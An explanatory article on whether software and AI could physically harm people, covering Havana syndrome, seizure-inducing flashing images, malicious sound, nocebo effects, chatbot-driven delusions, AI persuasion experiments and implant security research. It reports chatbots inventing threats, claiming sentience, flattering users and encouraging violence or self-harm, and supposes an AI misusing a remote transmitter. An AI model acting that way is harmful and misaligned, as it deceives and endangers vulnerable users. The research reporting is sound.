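In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Havana began to report sudden headaches, vertigo and other symptoms. Most of them described a loud noise and pressure in the ears that lasted about 30 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2026). Americans have since reported more than 1,500 cases worldwide. The US government calls them anomalous health incidents.

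Strong microwave pulses might cause something like a noise followed by dizziness. In 2020, a committee of the US National Academies judged pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible explanation for some of the cases. In February 2022, a second panel, which advised the intelligence agencies, concluded that such energy could plausibly explain the cases' core features, but acknowledged gaps in the information. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, led both groups. In CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, he said that most of the research they found on such effects came from the former Soviet Union. Scientific American's *Soviet-Era Pseudoscience Lurks behind ‘Havana Syndrome’ Worries* argues that poor studies and fantastic claims have long fed fears of Russian brain weapons.

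Both groups were judging which explanation best fitted the symptoms, and no one had detected microwaves at the scene. The Conversation's *Scientists suggest US embassies were hit with high-power microwaves* mentions another 2020 finding, that nearby electronic devices kept working. This fits pulses strong enough to hear but too weak to disrupt electronics. It fits less well with brain injury through pressure, because Dagro and colleagues expect that pulses strong enough to form bubbles in the brain would also disturb or damage electronics. Much higher frequencies would interfere less with equipment, but the skull blocks most of their energy.

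In January 2026, the independent journalist Sasha Ingber and CNN reported that the US government had secretly bought a device that some investigators suspected of causing the illness. According to Lillis, Bertrand and colleagues in *Pentagon bought device through undercover operation*, the device emits pulsed radio waves, fits in a backpack and contains Russian parts. Homeland Security Investigations, a US law-enforcement agency, bought it with Pentagon money at the end of the Biden administration, and the Pentagon had been testing it for more than a year. Also in January 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) opened an inquiry into the reported purchase.

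Confidential sources told CBS News in March (*Former CIA officer criticizes the agency's investigation into Havana Syndrome*) that the device uses relatively little power, has a range of several hundred feet and can send its beam through windows and drywall. They also said that rats and sheep exposed to it had injuries consistent with those of Havana syndrome patients. If so, this would be the most direct evidence for a weapon. But the government has published neither the animal results nor the pulse energy at a known distance, and the sources did not link the device to any incident. The low power may be an average, in which case the peak could still be very high. If the peak is also low, the pressure mechanism cannot explain a brain injury hundreds of feet away.

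Relman proposed another mechanism, in which pulses drive the brain and heart by imitating their natural electrical rhythms. But even if a microwave beam switches on and off at a slow rhythm, the electric field within each pulse still reverses far too fast to make a nerve fire in the ordinary way, so this proposal needs its own experimental support.

Strobel and Nakashima report in *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway* that a government scientist in Norway, who doubted that microwaves could cause such symptoms, built a pulsed microwave machine, tested it on himself in 2024 and developed neurological symptoms. Their sources said that his symptoms differed from those of a classic case and that the test did not prove an attack by a foreign state. A single self-test has no comparison group, and the scientist knew when the machine was on. Pardesi, reporting for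 Reuters, could not immediately verify the story. Skeptic's *Selling Fear and Half-Truths* reports that the Norwegian government says it knows nothing about such a test.

### The case against

In March 2023, US intelligence agencies concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible for Havana syndrome. *‘Havana syndrome’ brain injuries in hundreds of U.S. overseas staff* (Merchant, 2023) reported that investigators had reviewed about 1,500 cases in 96 countries and traced many to other possible causes, such as illness and faulty ventilation. They also examined a core group of about two dozen cases and linked none to an adversary. They found no credible evidence that any adversary had a weapon capable of causing the symptoms. The United States had also detected confusion among some foreign governments, including some that suspected an American plot.

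Foster (2023) reports in *Can the microwave auditory effect be "weaponized"?* that an expert group commissioned by the State Department had also examined the microwave theory in detail and found no evidence that anyone had used microwaves.

Most of the agencies stood by their conclusion in January 2025. Two disagreed in part, judging that there was a "roughly even" chance that a foreign actor had developed or used a weapon that could cause some of the symptoms. Strobel and Nakashima identify them as the National Security Agency and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center. Skeptic argues against the device on the grounds that the majority did not change its conclusion after the government acquired it. That argument is fairly weak, because the tests had barely begun.

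In a study published in 2024, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scanned the brains of 81 federal workers and relatives who had reported incidents and found no differences from a comparison group. According to Scientific American's *Pentagon Reportedly Testing Radio Wave Device Linked to ‘Havana Syndrome’*, lead author Carlo Pierpaoli cautioned that an event could have caused their symptoms without leaving the lasting changes seen after severe trauma or stroke. The scans make severe, lasting brain damage less likely in these patients, but they provide little evidence about whether the inner ear was temporarily disturbed.

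Some of the first patients in Cuba recorded the sounds they believed had harmed them. Skeptic reports that scientists later identified eight of these recordings as the mating call of a cricket. The Frey effect could not have produced the recordings, but the patients may also have heard something else. Headaches, fatigue and poor concentration are common in the general population, so a worldwide request to report them was bound to gather unrelated cases. Expectation can also cause symptoms, and people who develop them this way still suffer.

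### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Her office said that analysts had excluded relevant intelligence, misrepresented sources and suppressed alternative analyses. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that her office also accused the agencies of relying on an ethically flawed medical study and limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion based on an absence of evidence.

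NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the decision. New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment* quotes him as saying that the NIH study was never designed to determine whether a foreign adversary or an external mechanism had caused the illness. He was also troubled by findings that people outside the NIH might have coerced patients into taking part. Coercion would be a serious ethical breach, but it would not by itself make the brain scans wrong.

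If Gabbard's criticisms are correct, the two assessments deserve much less weight, and the excluded intelligence might support the theory of an attack. But none of the stated grounds shows that an attack happened. An agency can reach a correct conclusion through poor analysis, and withdrawing the judgment "very unlikely" leaves the question open.

The investigation has continued. In July, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's Anomalous Health Incidents Cross-Functional Team was using a phone-tracking company to look for people and activities of interest. In October, Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom* relayed a journalist's report that the Walter Reed military hospital had treated at least six new suspected cases since the summer. The hospital had not confirmed this. In November, a lawyer for affected Canadian diplomats wrote in Legal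 500's *Havana Syndrome* (2026) that new reporting on intelligence work at Canada's embassy in Havana justified an independent inquiry. He acknowledged that the reporting did not establish what had made his clients ill.

The public evidence indicates only that strong microwave pulses can make people hear sounds and that much stronger ones might upset their balance. Claims that a backpack device has caused lasting brain injuries from hundreds of feet away need support from published measurements and animal experiments that other laboratories can check.

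### Why a software update cannot turn a phone into a weapon

Even if the strongest claims about the device are true, it is a purpose-built transmitter that someone has to acquire, power and place within range of the victim. Software can shape only the pulses that a transmitter is able to produce. So although the sources quoted by CBS News describe the device's software as more important than its hardware, a program could make a phone do the same only if the phone's transmitter could produce the necessary pulses.

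A home router sends out about 0.1 watts. A phone usually sends out a few tenths of a watt at most, with bursts of up to 2 watts on older networks. Dagro and colleagues' 8-million-watt source is 80 million times as powerful as the router and 4 million times as powerful as the phone's strongest burst. Even a phone held against the head, where distance no longer weakens the signal, emits too little energy. A 5-microsecond pulse of 50 joules per square metre delivers about 1 joule to an area the size of a head. A 2-watt phone emits 0.00001 joules in that time, so even if the head absorbed all of it, it would receive 100,000 times less energy than from the pulse.

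Software can change a radio's channel, timing and output power, but the amplifier limits how high the power can go. Its transistors can handle only so much voltage and current, so beyond a certain point a stronger input no longer produces a proportionally stronger output. For example, a peak of 5 volts across a typical 50-ohm antenna delivers a quarter of a watt. Delivering 8 million watts to the same antenna would take about 28,000 volts, far more than a phone's circuits can produce or withstand.

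A phone's battery holds plenty of energy for a 40-joule pulse, but the phone has no parts that could release it as microwaves within 5 microseconds. Transmitting for longer would not help, because energy that arrives too slowly warms tissue instead of adding to the pressure wave. Matching the source's power would take 80 million hijacked routers, and they would still lack an antenna to focus it.

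An AI could pose this kind of danger only by gaining control of a suitable transmitter or getting people to build and place one. CBS's sources say the device can be operated remotely, so if it works as described, an AI with access to its controls might be able to use it. Large radars already exist, but a powerful transmitter is not necessarily a weapon. The engineer in the radar beam heard only a distracting noise.

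## Can screens, sound or words injure a person?

An ordinary phone or laptop can affect the nerves through its screen and speaker, although its magnetic field and radio signal cannot make a brain cell fire. The eyes and ears turn light and sound into nerve signals using energy from the body's own cells, so even a weak source can have a strong effect through the senses. Words can also affect the body if the reader believes them.

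### Flashing light

Flashing lights, bold regular patterns and certain video sequences can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so an ordinary screen can directly cause one. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, give the usual estimate that about 1 person in 4,000 has the condition. According to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, about 5% of people with epilepsy are prone to seizures from flickering light, and the striped patterns that can cause seizures can also provoke migraines. Photosensitivity begins at age 14 on average, and most people do not outgrow it.

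Each flash makes many neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, fire at about the same time. Most brains have mechanisms that stop this synchronized firing from spreading. Those mechanisms may be impaired in photosensitive people, who have a seizure if enough neurons fire together.

Many people at risk don't know it, because doctors rarely test for photosensitivity unless someone has already had a seizure. In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with a flashing sequence, and 685 children went to hospital. For 76% of the viewers who had seizures, it was their first, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*. More people sought medical help later that evening, after news programmes showed the clip again.

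An official report found that over 10% of viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness. That is about 400 times the share of the population with photosensitive epilepsy, so the condition cannot account for most of the cases. Flashing can be unpleasant for people who never have seizures, and alarm may have added to the number of cases.

Britain already had rules by then, because a television advertisement for instant noodles had caused seizures in at least three people in 1993. The simplest rule now in use is in the strictest level of the international accessibility guidelines for websites, which forbids anything that flashes more than three times in a second. Most other standards start from the same limit and also take into account a flash's brightness and size.

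Such limits seem to work well. According to one model of the 2001 British rules, only 0.1% of the people who respond to the strongest flicker would remain at risk if programmes complied. The model treats the risk factors as independent of one another, an assumption researchers have hardly tested. No limit protects everyone. Jordan and Vanderheiden mention rare patients who respond to a single bright flash.

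The rules also don't protect people completely. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, found 30 television broadcasts between 2005 and 2021 that exceeded its guidelines. Such rules may not cover other products with lights. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, whose seizures began when they looked at a flashing pen that was popular among children.

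### Flashing images as a weapon

People have used flashing images to attack others since at least 2008, when users posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. The best-known victim is the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written about his own epilepsy. In December 2016, someone sent him a flashing image on Twitter with the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". He had an eight-minute seizure, according to court documents cited in ABA Journal's *Twitter user charged with aggravated assault for sending strobe image*.

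A Texas grand jury indicted John Rayne Rivello for assault. The indictment, quoted by Fortune (2017), lists the "deadly weapon" as a tweet, a GIF (a short looping animation), an electronic device and hands. Federal prosecutors also charged him with cyberstalking but later dropped the case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure*. NZ Herald's *Epilepsy Foundation was targeted in mass strobe cyberattack* reports that he was due to plead guilty to aggravated assault in Texas. The article also describes a larger attack in 2019, in which hackers sent flashing images to thousands of the Epilepsy Foundation's followers.

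Sending flashing images with intent to harm someone with epilepsy has been a specific offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024, under section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the sender intended harm, which includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure, and had no reasonable excuse. The campaign for the law began after trolls flooded the Epilepsy Society's online profile with flashing images while Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for the charity. Zach was unharmed, but other people reported seizures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

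The offence also covers causing someone else's message to be sent, so it could probably apply to a person who told an AI agent to send the images. If an AI produced a flashing image by mistake, no one would have had the required intent.

A flashing screen is the most direct way an AI's output could affect a person's body, because the screen is already in front of the reader. A chat window that displays only plain text will not flash, but many chatbots can also write small web pages and animations that run next to the conversation, and one of those could flash through malice or careless design. The main danger would be to photosensitive readers. People, not AI systems, carried out the attacks described here.

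Some settings offer partial protection. Since 2023, Apple's phones, computers and television boxes have had a setting that dims flashing lights in videos, and several social networks let users stop videos from playing automatically. A person may not look away in time, since reacting takes at least 160 milliseconds. People who know they are photosensitive can also cover one eye with a hand and watch screens from a distance in a well-lit room.

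### Sound and virtual reality

Software controls speakers directly, and loud sound can damage hearing. Matt Wixey, a security researcher at the consultancy PwC and a doctoral student at University College London, presented his research on this risk in *Sound Effects* (Wixey, 2019), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON. He tested whether malware could make consumer devices emit very high or very low tones at levels above the recommended maximums. Some people cannot hear such tones, so they might not know to move away.

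Wixey tested devices including a laptop, a phone, headphones, a smart speaker and a vehicle-mounted loudspeaker. He placed each one in a chamber that absorbs echoes, took control of its sound, played each tone for ten minutes and measured the output. No people took part. Dark Reading's *Hackers can hurt victims with noise* reports that some devices reached volumes that could annoy people almost at once or damage their hearing after a fairly short exposure. The smart speaker gave off a burning smell and never worked properly again, and Wixey warned that components burning out could start a fire. He reported the problem to the manufacturers, who told him they had issued updates.

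The tests show that software can push some devices past a guideline, but they do not show that this would injure anyone. Wixey notes that the guidelines for very high tones differ considerably and are often based on small samples, mostly of adult men at work. He found no reports of such tones causing permanent hearing loss, although some studies describe temporary loss, headaches and nausea. He tested only a few devices, and some of the attacks required the attacker to be nearby or on the same local network.

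Wixey calls headphones a significant concern, partly because young people often use them at high volume. For audible sound, a widely used American workplace guideline allows 85 decibels for eight hours and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that, so it allows 15 minutes at 100 decibels. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a source that produces 100 decibels at 1 cm produces only about 60 at 1 m, roughly the level of a conversation. Headphones are too close to the ear for distance to reduce the sound this way, but wearers who can hear the sound can take them off.

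A virtual-reality (VR) headset hides the room behind a computer-generated scene, so the wearer relies on software to avoid walls and stairs. Security researchers have shown that someone who controls the software can shift the scene gradually, so that wearers correct their steps without realising it and can end up where the attacker wants them. An attacker can also alter the virtual boundary that warns wearers before they walk into something. Any injury would come from a fall or a collision, so a clear floor and a second person in the room reduce the danger even if the software is compromised.

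### How a false threat can cause real symptoms

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is sending a signal into their nerves, and the user believes it. Fear releases adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the muscles tense. Fast breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause dizziness and tingling in the fingers and around the mouth. The user also notices small aches and twitches they would normally ignore. These sensations are much like what they might expect from an attack on their nerves.

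Doctors call this the nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm causes symptoms or makes them worse. It is the counterpart of the placebo effect. In drug trials, for example, some patients given a dummy pill report the side effects they have heard about.

The most relevant evidence comes from people who say that phones, Wi-Fi or power lines make them ill, a condition often called electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Researchers have tested many of them in double-blind trials, in which neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knows whether the transmitter is on. Suppose a volunteer sits through ten sessions and says after each one whether the transmitter was on. Someone who is guessing will get about five right and has roughly a 1% chance of getting nine or more. Among a hundred volunteers who are guessing, about one would score that high by chance, so researchers have to retest anyone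 who does.

Across several dozen experiments of this kind, volunteers as a group have not been able to tell real exposure from sham. Many developed headaches, tingling or other symptoms during the trials, but about as often with sham exposure as with the real signal. The symptoms were real, and some were severe, but the field did not appear to cause them.

People who believe they are sensitive to electromagnetic fields object that the trials used the wrong signals, that a laboratory is stressful, and that their symptoms can take hours or days to appear. These are fair reasons not to rule out every reaction, but they don't explain as well why people who said they reacted within minutes to a signal like the one in the trial reacted just as often when it was off.

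If a silent transmitter can give someone a headache because they think it is on, a chatbot's false claim to control nerves can presumably do the same. The effect depends on belief, so it would not harm someone who ignored the message, and it could not burn skin or stop a heart at a chosen moment. The main danger is that a user who feels tingling takes it as proof of the threat and becomes more frightened, which makes the tingling worse. Wixey mentions this effect, known as the nocebo effect, as a possible explanation for some complaints about very high-pitched sound.

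### Delusions involving chatbots

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change when the evidence contradicts it. People had delusions about machines long before computers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Unlike that imaginary machine, a chatbot replies to the person and may agree with the delusion.

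Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, told the BBC that in August 2025, after his cat died, he began talking to Ani, a character in xAI's chatbot Grok, for up to five hours a day. SAN's *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for ‘war’*, which retells the BBC's report, says Ani claimed to have read the minutes of an xAI meeting about having him watched. Ani named employees and a surveillance company, and Hourican looked them up and found that they were real. Then he saw a drone hovering near his house, and his phone stopped accepting its passcode.

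Ani eventually told Hourican that people were coming that night who "will kill you if you don't act now". At three in the morning he went outside armed with a hammer, but the street was empty. Thubron's *Grok convinced a man it was sentient* quotes him as saying that if a van had been parked there, he would have smashed its windscreen.

The sequence of events comes mainly from Hourican's account, although the BBC obtained his video of the drone and published some of what Ani said. Neither SAN nor Thubron offers any evidence that xAI or anyone else had him watched. The real names prove little, because a model can learn them from public text and put them into an invented story. The BBC reported that Hourican had no history of delusions or psychosis, and that xAI did not respond to its request for comment.

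Ani didn't need access to any equipment to create this danger. Hourican could have used his own hammer to hurt a stranger in a parked van because of a threat that didn't exist.

He was one of 14 people who described such experiences to the BBC. Another, a Japanese neurologist, said ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that there was a bomb in his backpack. He later attacked his wife, was arrested and spent two months in hospital. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models do well in sensitive situations.

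A lawsuit against Google concerns the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. His father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, told Gavalas that it was his wife. According to the complaint, Gavalas drove 90 miles to a warehouse near Miami's airport with a knife and tactical gear because Gemini had said he could get its robot body there. He later died by suicide. The complaint says he had no documented history of mental illness and accuses the chatbot of driving him to his death. These are one side's allegations, and even if the court accepts the contents of the chat logs, it will be hard to establish how far the conversations caused his death.

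Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, studied such conversations by collecting 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They developed 28 labels for what a message might contain and had another AI model apply them. Humans checked a sample of 560 messages, and the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

The model found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and false claims or hints that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. Flattery and agreement appeared in over 70% of the chatbots' messages by one of the paper's figures and over 80% by another. Conversations tended to last longer after a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. That is a correlation, and perhaps users who were already absorbed both prompted such claims and kept talking.

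The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence by hand. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. They encouraged it 17% or 33% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

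The study cannot show how common this is among ordinary users. Some of the 19 came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots and some through journalists, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. Most of the conversations, 81%, were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, although the logs from GPT-5 also contained flattery and delusions. The study therefore describes what happens in conversations that go wrong, but it does not settle whether the chatbot started the delusion or reinforced one that was already forming.

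The risk also varies by model. Thubron reports that the social psychologist Luke Nicholls tested five models in simulated conversations and found Grok the most likely to lead a user into delusion. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude were more likely to steer the user away.

### How persuasive chatbots are

These cases raise the question of whether an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford ran the most thorough test so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports their four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

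In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat with an AI about something non-political, and did not tell them whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did, and far further than any group of human persuaders did.

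| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and prepared for about eight hours. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI, they still lost.

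The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

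Ani's warnings to Hourican were just as detailed. Besides the names, they included times, the drone's altitude and its supposed call sign. The experiments did not test threats, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a lot of specific detail is poor evidence that a claim is true.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person on average, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

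The effects largely faded within months. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

A 13-point shift on a policy question is impressive, but it is far from controlling someone's mind. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and they had little to lose by changing their answer. Getting someone to move pennies to a charity is also much easier than getting them to hurt themselves or another person, or to carry out physical tasks for an AI. But Hourican talked to Ani for hours every day, far longer than anyone in the experiments talked to a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated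 conversations make the effects last or grow.

### What to do after receiving a threat

The first step is to take a screenshot, if possible, and end the chat. Asking the chatbot whether it meant the threat only produces more text from the same chatbot. When Hourican confronted Ani because nobody had come, it generated a different story in which he was still in danger.

The next step is to show the message to someone trustworthy and check the claim with them away from the chatbot. A false threat may include accurate details, so finding that a named employee exists does not show that the employee is watching anyone. It is more useful to find out which device could cause the harm, where it is and what the chatbot is connected to. If the message claims control of a phone or an account, the user can check the security settings from another device or ask a technician to look.

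The user should also report the message to the company that runs the chatbot, which can examine the logs and correct the fault. If a person might be behind the threat, or someone has sent flashing images on purpose, the user should report it to the police.

If fear, poor sleep or physical symptoms persist, the user should see a doctor. Symptoms that began with a false threat can still need treatment, and they may have another cause. Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or feels driven to pick up a weapon against an attacker that only the chatbot has described, needs urgent help from a crisis line or the emergency services. Anyone who has a first seizure, or one that lasts longer than five minutes, needs an ambulance.

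## Can software do harm through an implant?

Unlike a phone or laptop, a medical implant with electrodes in the heart or brain can stimulate muscle or nerves directly. Whether software can hurt the patient depends on who can send the implant instructions and what its circuits allow it to do.

### Devices that record and devices that deliver

A pacemaker contains a battery and a small computer, usually with one or more wires running into the heart. If a heartbeat does not come in time, the pacemaker sends a pulse of a few millionths of a joule, enough to make the heart muscle contract. An implantable defibrillator also checks for dangerous rhythms and can stop them with a shock of up to about 40 joules. Millions of people have one of these devices.

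More than a million people use insulin pumps. Most pumps sit outside the body and use a motor to push insulin through a thin tube under the skin. Many recent pumps take readings from a glucose sensor and adjust the dose automatically. The danger comes from the drug, since too much insulin can lower blood sugar far enough to cause unconsciousness or death.

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a stimulator, usually in the chest. The stimulator sends steady pulses, often more than 100 a second, to treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders. *Deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Gunduz and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of devices implanted worldwide at about 300,000. Fewer people are probably living with one now, since some patients have died and others have had a stimulator replaced. The manufacturer Medtronic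 (2025) says it has treated more than 185,000 people with DBS since 1987.

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer, and people use the term both for implants that only record and for implants that stimulate. Neuralink's N1 implant records brain signals associated with intended movements through flexible threads, and software translates the signals into commands for a computer (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026). On 25 November 2026, the company gave its latest count as "30+ participants" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial of the implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device.

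An implant with no circuit for delivering current cannot stimulate the brain, whatever its software does, although it could still overheat or stop working. Such an implant can do harm mainly through the equipment it controls. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant who used his N1 implant to give commands to an agent based on Grok that could carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice generated from his brain signals. Neuralink has tested these prototypes with one person and has not published detailed figures on their accuracy. If the software misinterpreted his brain signals, the agent might send a message he didn't intend, but the N1 gives Grok no means of sending current into his brain.

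Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would turn images from a camera into signals that stimulate the brain's visual areas, so that blind people might see something. On 3 December 2026 Elon Musk said the first one would come "soon", but nobody had yet tested it in people, according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). The FDA named it a "breakthrough device" in 2024, which IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* notes is not approval to sell it. If such an implant works, faulty software could show its user things that are not there.

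### Stimulators that adjust themselves

A conventional deep brain stimulator sends the same pulses until the patient or a clinician changes the settings. In February 2025 Medtronic announced US approval of an adaptive version, which responds to the patient's brain activity. The feature runs on the company's Percept stimulators, which more than 40,000 patients had received by then.

The electrodes pick up beta waves, a rhythm of about 13–30 cycles a second that tends to grow stronger when Parkinson's symptoms worsen. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the two methods used in the main trial. The first increases stimulation to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds when the beta signal rises above a single threshold, and lowers it to a lower limit just as fast when the signal falls below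 that threshold. The second has two thresholds, leaves stimulation unchanged while the signal is between them, and takes minutes to adjust.

The clinician sets both limits. Some earlier systems could reduce stimulation to zero, and in at least one study this occasionally brought symptoms back. The trial's doctors therefore set the lower limit high enough to give the patient adequate treatment.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that adaptive stimulation gave patients an average of about 1.4 more hours a day of good symptom control without troublesome involuntary movements. Results varied widely, and with the slower method, 22 patients did better than on constant stimulation and 13 did worse. The trial found no serious device-related problems during its extended follow-up.

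The system can still make wrong adjustments without an attack. Electrical signals from the heart and disturbances from movement can contaminate the brain recording, causing stimulation to rise or fall at the wrong time. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports this problem in a study of eight patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the built-in protections against false signals too basic to solve it fully. The clinician's limits restrict the size of a wrong adjustment but do not prevent one.

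### What security researchers have found

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin and colleagues (2008) studied a defibrillator introduced in the United States in 2003 and worked out enough of its radio communication to send it commands from their own equipment. The slides for *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) list possible effects of such attacks, including revealing the patient's name and diagnosis, turning off treatment and triggering fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping blood. Halperin and colleagues tested only one model, at short range in a laboratory, so their experiments don't show how vulnerable today's devices are.

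In 2016 Pycroft and colleagues called unauthorised control of a brain implant "brainjacking". *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* explains their distinction between blind attacks, which need no detailed knowledge of the patient, and targeted attacks, which use such knowledge. Switching off the stimulator is a blind attack. The effect of an attack would depend on where the electrodes are, the patient's illness and anatomy, and the stimulator's design. An attacker could disturb movement or mood in some patients but could not produce any thought or action at will. At the time of publication, the paper reported no known attack of this kind on a deep brain stimulator.

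In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States to fix a security flaw in their firmware, the software built into a device. Someone within radio range could have exploited the flaw to drain the battery or change the pacing. Clinic staff could install the update without removing the pacemaker, in about three minutes, while it ran in a backup mode. The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw, but it warned that the update carried a very small risk of making the device fail, so patients had to weigh the two risks with their doctors.

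In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a Yale-led analysis, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) considered newer brain implants that accept software updates and connect to phones or computers. They sorted the threats by the access an attacker would need, from physical contact to an internet connection. They worried more about remote attacks than physical tampering, because an implant inside the body is hard to reach. They also warned that some older medical devices treat anyone who connects as authorised.

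Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven existing designs encrypted their data. The survey is a poor guide to what patients carry now because it is old and includes research chips. A lack of encryption exposes data but does not necessarily let an outsider send commands. Schroder and colleagues did not attack any devices. Their most alarming scenario, in which a hack harvests people's thoughts and disorients a whole population, assumes that millions of people have similar implants, whereas Neuralink has about 30 participants.

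A more immediate concern is that someone could mislead the software that interprets a patient's brain signals by manipulating what the patient sees or hears, without connecting to the implant. With a recording implant, this would send a wrong command to a computer. With an adaptive stimulator, it could change the treatment, though a trick that works on one kind of decoder may not work on a device that measures beta waves.

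There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker injuring a patient through an implant or an insulin pump. This is only moderately reassuring, because doctors investigating a sudden heart problem may not look for a cyberattack, and an older device may not have recorded one.

Faulty software has injured patients. In 2024 the FDA reported more than 200 injuries linked to a phone app for a Tandem insulin pump. The app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The harm was accidental, and it didn't require the app to command an overdose.

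### Limits inside the device

Some implants exchange data through coils that must be within centimetres of each other, while others use radio links that reach several metres. A short range stops distant attackers only if no device near the patient can relay their commands. A phone that can change an implant's settings, for example, may also be connected to the internet. A bedside monitor that can only send readings to a clinic gives an attacker much less control.

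Authentication checks that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and for changing treatment. They also recommend letting patients block access and turn off an implant's network connection when it isn't needed.

Strict authentication can endanger an unconscious patient who needs emergency treatment at a hospital that lacks the login. Denning and colleagues proposed a wearable device that would stop the implant from responding to unfamiliar equipment. Emergency staff could take the wearable off to gain access. Security checks also use the implant's battery, and replacing an implant may require surgery, so Halperin and colleagues looked for defences that draw no power from it.

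Even a command from an approved source should not be able to exceed safe limits. A stimulator's circuits can cap the current, whatever the software setting. Such limits work best inside the implant, because a warning on a clinician's screen protects only against mistakes made at that screen. A cap on insulin doses is harder to choose, because a dose that one person needs after a meal could be dangerous for another.

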